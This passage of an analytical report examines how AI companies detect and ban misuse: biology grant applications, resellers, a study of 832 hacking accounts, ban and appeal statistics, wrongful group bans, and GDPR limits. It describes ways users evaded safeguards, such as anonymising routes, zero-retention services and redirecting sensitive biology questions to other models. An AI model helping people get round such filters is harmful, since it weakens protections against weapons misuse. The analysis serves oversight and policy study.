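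A tip gives investigators a place to start. Finding one was the main difficulty for the monitors that Khilar tested on large populations. A tip can also spread a mistake. If one company wrongly identifies a marketing agency as an influence operation and three others ban it on that company's word, the agency loses four services instead of one. Anthropic says it investigated for itself after OpenAI's tip. This is a useful safeguard, although two companies' conclusions are not fully independent when they come from the same lead.

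Sharing findings has little effect on models that operators run themselves. The Chinese status reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally, so no AI company would have received those prompts. Social media companies could still act on the resulting posts, and according to the user, they removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days.

### A grant application that the filter allowed

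Biological research is a harder problem because much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge could help produce a medicine or a weapon. Even an expert who knows exactly what a user is asking may not be able to tell whether the request is dangerous.

Anthropic describes a customer who used Claude to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a laboratory associated with a state. Anthropic's filter allowed the work because it had legitimate uses and a benign stated aim.

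The account looked much more suspicious than the application, and its details identified it as a reseller. Someone had opened it with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. It connected through anonymising infrastructure in the United States, and its operator logged in through proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used. In a few days, it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers.

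They showed that Anthropic had no reliable way of knowing who had asked for the research, but they didn't show that the research was dangerous. If another customer of the same reseller had been writing a history essay, that account's provenance would have been just as bad.

In another case, the filter blocked a grant application for work at a military research institute, and the combination of subject and institution led Anthropic to investigate further. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, so no prompts were stored for later review.

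After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. The developers also built a system that sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and their test failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic's filter would then receive fewer forbidden requests from the platform, even if the platform's customers were asking as many as before. Here too, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments.

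### The case for account and institutional signals

From these and three similar cases, Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't protect dual-use biology. A filter strict enough to stop every worrying project would also stop much medical research. In two cases involving toxins, the filter let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic built it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

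Anthropic therefore wants evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and enough stored data to notice misuse. It favours programmes that give approved researchers access to capabilities it restricts for everyone else. A university laboratory that had proved its identity could then get help that the filter would refuse an anonymous customer, so the extra information would help the company reduce wrongful refusals as well as catch misuse.

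The history of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme is also an argument for looking at institutions. The programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If scientists don't know what their research is for, reading their prompts won't reveal it, though the name of their institution may not reveal it either.

### Location and danger

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company doesn't say how many. If five did, a rule that treated all 35 as biological threats would be wrong about at least 30, and possibly more, since dual-use research is usually legitimate.

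The search also lacked a comparison group. Laboratories in Boston or London may do just as much dual-use research, and Anthropic hasn't published a similar count for them. Without that comparison, the 35 efforts aren't enough to conclude that a link to such an institution makes dangerous research more likely.

Outside experts were cautious about the five published cases. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that studying diseases already circulating in the world isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement isn't proof of a weapons programme either, because armed forces also pay for research that protects their troops. Koblentz said that evading access controls could be a sign of secrecy, or the scientists might just have wanted the best available tools. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible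 with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and it withheld their names and countries partly to protect them. It banned both accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. These bans don't show whether the research was dangerous, so it would be misleading to count them as biological threats in a statistic.

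Relying on location can also miss a researcher with harmful intentions at a well-known university in a supported country. That researcher would have a real name, an institutional email address and no need for a VPN, so every account signal would look good. To assess the project, Anthropic would need someone who understood the biology, and Koblentz would also want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and the source of the funding.

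## Ban statistics, mistaken bans and privacy

AI companies choose which cases to publish, mostly ones they solved. Those cases can show how investigators connected two accounts, but not how often they connect the wrong ones. Totals are more useful for estimating that error rate because they include routine bans and mistakes. Anthropic has published a study of 832 accounts it banned for hacking and half-yearly counts of all its bans and appeals.

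### 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, but the study doesn't report how many each found. It includes only accounts whose activity the researchers could describe in enough detail. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 are a very small and unusually well-documented share of banned accounts.

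The researchers matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the organisation MITRE. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. For example, a beginner who accidentally builds a working computer worm has no harmful intent and would score zero under multiplication, but adding the points still brings the case to a reviewer's attention. A high score therefore marks a worrying case but doesn't show that the user meant harm.

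The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but better detection of higher-risk abusers could produce the same change. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk abusers use a service in each half of the year. In the first half, the company bans 400 low-risk and 200 higher-risk abusers, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it bans 400 low-risk and 510 higher-risk abusers in the second half, the share rises to 56% even though the abusers haven't changed.

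Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that requests for help with phishing became 8.6% less common, while requests for help finding accounts inside a network, which usually means the attacker has already broken in, became 8.9% more common. This is some evidence of a real change, though a company that got better at detecting requests about finding accounts would see the same shift.

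Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users applied about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Risk also didn't depend on whether people used the chat interface, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network, was a better marker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

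Anthropic attributes this to AI letting unskilled people do work that used to require an expert. This is plausible, but the study has no figures from before AI models for comparison. Because of how Anthropic found the accounts, the link between skill and risk may also look weaker among banned accounts than it is among attackers in general. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other models. Anthropic may also notice unskilled users mainly when they attempt something serious.

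The finding is still useful in practice, because a reviewer who ranked these cases by apparent skill would often get the order wrong. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Such software might leave a distinctive rate pattern. But the study doesn't report rate patterns, account provenance or linkage, so nobody can use it to test whether infrastructure signals improved detection.

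Anthropic also can't tell from a sample of banned accounts how many abusers it missed. The 832 could be most of the hackers on the service or 1% of them, and the data might look the same. To estimate recall, Anthropic would have to examine a random sample of accounts that nobody had flagged. If abuse were as rare among them as in the earlier base-rate example, 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to read the conversations of 10,000 customers to find about ten abusers. The estimate would still be rough, and the review would be a considerable intrusion on the privacy of the other 9,990.

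### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table compares these totals with the company's earlier ones, starting with those in Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
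| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many involved hacking, resellers or users in countries it doesn't serve. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, but by January Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This change can't explain the latest jump, because the stated grounds were the same in both periods.

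About 11% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the first half of 2026. The low rate could mean that most of the bans were right, though a Chinese news article, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), took it as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one abuser. Anthropic also has a financial reason not to ban too freely. Customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to a company filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

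The 11% isn't the error rate, the share of all bans that were mistaken. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appeal aren't typical. Someone who has lost a paid account and a year of work has more reason to appeal than someone who can open another free account. Abusers appeal as well, as Rosen said of Meta's users, and reviewers can wrongly accept or reject an appeal.

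Even if all 42,000 reversals corrected real mistakes, they are compatible with very different error rates. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers accepted 80% of those appeals, there were 42,000 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 105,000 mistaken bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only a tenth appealed and reviewers accepted half of those appeals, there were 840,000, or 7.4%.

The higher success rate in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because a larger share of Anthropic's bans may have been mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The steady rate of appeals doesn't rule out more mistakes. Successful appeals rose from about 12 to 37 per 10,000 bans, an increase too small to stand out among some 350 appeals.

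Counting accounts instead of customers can make the error rate of bans look lower. If a company bans 99,000 accounts belonging to one reseller and 1,000 accounts belonging to 1,000 innocent customers, 1% of the banned accounts are mistakes, but 1,000 of the 1,001 banned customers are innocent.

A company could measure its error rate by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If they found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. Sampling bans based on content, linkage and location separately would show which signals caused the mistakes.

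### Figures from other companies

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In its report for 2024, OpenAI gave no error rate for account terminations. It said that trained staff typically review the violations that can lead to termination, and that a person reviews each appeal. It also said that its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but this doesn't show how many customers lost their accounts by mistake.

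OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content, so its totals can't be compared directly with Anthropic's ban counts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

Google and Microsoft report under the same law for their search engines, but complaints about search results are a poor guide to mistaken bans from an AI service. Google Search also reported 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes, according to Maynard's *DSA appeals*. Across online platforms in the EU, the European Commission reports that companies reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. This is nearly three times Anthropic's rate, but it covers decisions about posts as well as accounts.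 A company with stricter appeal reviewers would also reverse fewer decisions even if it made just as many mistakes.

### How one wrong link can ban a group

An investigator who trusts a wrong link between accounts may ban hundreds of innocent people, while a reviewer who misreads a conversation may ban only one. Suppose an IT contractor sets up AI subscriptions for 12 small firms and pays for them all with one card. If someone at one firm runs a scam, the shared card makes the other 11 look involved, even though all it shows is that they hired the same contractor.

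Chains of links are riskier still. If each link is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of five links is entirely correct only 77% of the time. One false link can also join two large groups. For example, an employee using a VPN while travelling might share an internet address with a reseller's account. If the employee also shares an office internet address with 300 colleagues, a program that follows every link would connect all of them to the reseller.

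If the company then bans the office's accounts, an auditor who checks new accounts from there will find that each shares an address with hundreds of banned ones. These matches look like strong evidence, even though they all come from one false link.

Intermediaries create similar problems. A student who buys cheap access from a website may not know that the site is an unauthorised reseller, so it would be wrong to treat the student as part of a distillation campaign that uses the same accounts.

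There is little public evidence of wrongful group bans. In a Hacker Q&A thread, one anonymous user reported losing all five accounts on a single device, and another wondered whether a VPN had caused a ban. Neither knew the reason, and five accounts on one device could reasonably look suspicious.

Anthropic can restrict whole groups. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users that an organisation they belong to may be on hold for "unusual activity" even if their own account is in good standing. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the entire API account, so a few users of an app could cause its developer to receive a warning.

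### Using security data to enforce conduct rules

A customer who provides a phone number to protect an account may not expect the company to use it to find their other accounts. In Europe, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes.

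Companies can still use the data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Article 6 requires them to consider how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which they collected the data, and how sensitive the data is. They must also consider the consequences for the person and whether there are safeguards, such as encryption or replacing identifying details with codes.

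Suppose an AI company records login addresses to stop account theft. Using them to find a thief's other accounts is very close to that purpose. Finding a scammer's other accounts is probably close enough too, since few customers would be surprised. Tracing someone who had only written insulting stories with the model would be harder to justify, because the harm is smaller and the customer had less reason to expect to be traced.

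The GDPR's introductory recitals are most helpful to security teams. Under Recital 49, a company has a legitimate interest in processing data where strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security, such as to prevent unauthorised access. This fits the investigation of a stolen key. Recital 47 covers fraud prevention in similar terms, which fits the investigation of a stolen payment card. A paying customer who asks for abusive text has broken a conduct rule without breaching a technical control, so the company needs a separate justification. It might rely on another legitimate interest, but would have to weigh that against the customer's rights.

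A company can avoid some of this difficulty by telling customers from the start that it will use their data for security and to enforce its rules. But it has to describe these purposes specifically. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, Europe's data protection regulators gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a description that is usually too vague without more detail. The opinion predates the GDPR, which kept the same basic principle.

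These rules concern what a company does with data rather than which department does it, so merging the teams under one executive doesn't make an incompatible use lawful. Separate departments may still share data for a compatible use. Sharing conversations with security staff generally needs more care than telling trust and safety staff that two devices match, because conversations can reveal a person's health, religion or political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

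Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot account could have such an effect on someone whose business depends on it, though it might not for a hobbyist. A ban may still count as fully automated if a human reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

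### Identity checks and stored conversations

An identity check requires individuals to show a physical government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic can view the images Persona stores when it needs to, for example during an appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona also collects templates of users' facial geometry. Unlike a stolen card, this data couldn't be replaced if it leaked. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page did not specify how long the data would be kept.

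Anthropic isn't entirely consistent about why it verifies identity. It promises to use verification data only to confirm who customers are, but also says the checks help it enforce its usage policies. Another version of *Identity verification on Claude* lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. These uses may all be lawful, but a customer who read only the first promise might not expect the others.

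In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identities with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic hadn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. It doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but a passport is evidence of citizenship rather than location. If Anthropic treated the passports as evidence that these users were in Russia, an identity check that could have prevented mistaken bans caused them.

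As in biology, verification can also help honest customers. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model interrupted routine work by legitimate security professionals. Guru and colleagues describe a verification programme that lets network defenders continue such work. A security tester may accept showing identification in exchange for fewer refusals, but a customer who only wants help with a cover letter benefits much less.

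Keeping conversations for longer involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic requires queries to Fable to be retained for 30 days, and Mishcon de Reya expects this requirement to deter some privacy-conscious customers. But with a shorter period, evidence of a slow campaign could be lost. Khilar's most cautious test took about three weeks to detect even an obvious campaign, so under a 30-day limit investigators would then have about nine days before they began to lose its earliest messages.

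A company could delete conversations after 30 days but keep login times and IP addresses longer for a system like SynchroTrap. Brown and colleagues' record of each user's most suspicious requests is far shorter than a full history, but it could give a misleading impression of the user if it leaked.

### Limiting the damage from mistakes

Companies can keep using shared signals and reduce the loss of privacy by restricting access to them. Microsoft already requires a manager's approval before staff read flagged content. A company could similarly protect infrastructure records by showing reviewers a coded label, such as "same device as four banned accounts", and revealing the device's details only if the case required it.

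Human review of every ban would be expensive. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans amount to about 63,000 a day, and spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 people working eight-hour shifts. If all those accounts belonged to networks of 300, however, there would be only 210 networks a day, and 27 people could spend an hour on each. Human review therefore takes the least time per account for large networks, where one mistake would do the most damage.

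A reviewer could start by checking ten random accounts from each network. If a false link had put 100 innocent customers in a network of 300 accounts, the chance that all ten accounts were abusive would be less than 2%. If only 15 of the 300 were innocent, that chance would be about 60%. Spot checks are therefore likely to reveal that a program has wrongly joined two groups, but they can easily miss a few bystanders. Those people need a way to appeal, or a milder first response such as the challenges that Facebook gave to suspicious accounts.

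Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. According to its help page, replies are taking longer than usual. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign by users, asks for a genuine review, a reason for the ban and a way to return. Precise reasons would help resellers avoid detection, but if Anthropic gave no reason at all, the innocent IT contractor wouldn't know to send the invoices that explain the card.

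The person handling the appeal also needs to see the link. Someone who read only the 11 firms' conversations would find nothing wrong but couldn't tell whether the card connected the firms to the scam. If one firm won its appeal, the company should recheck the other ten without waiting for them to appeal, since most bans never lead to one.

Independent review is harder to arrange. Under the Digital Services Act, users of online platforms can take some disputes to a body outside the company. The Appeals Centre, one of these bodies, reported in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review their decisions. To review a ban that relied on linkage, it would also need payment or device records, which may include data about other customers.
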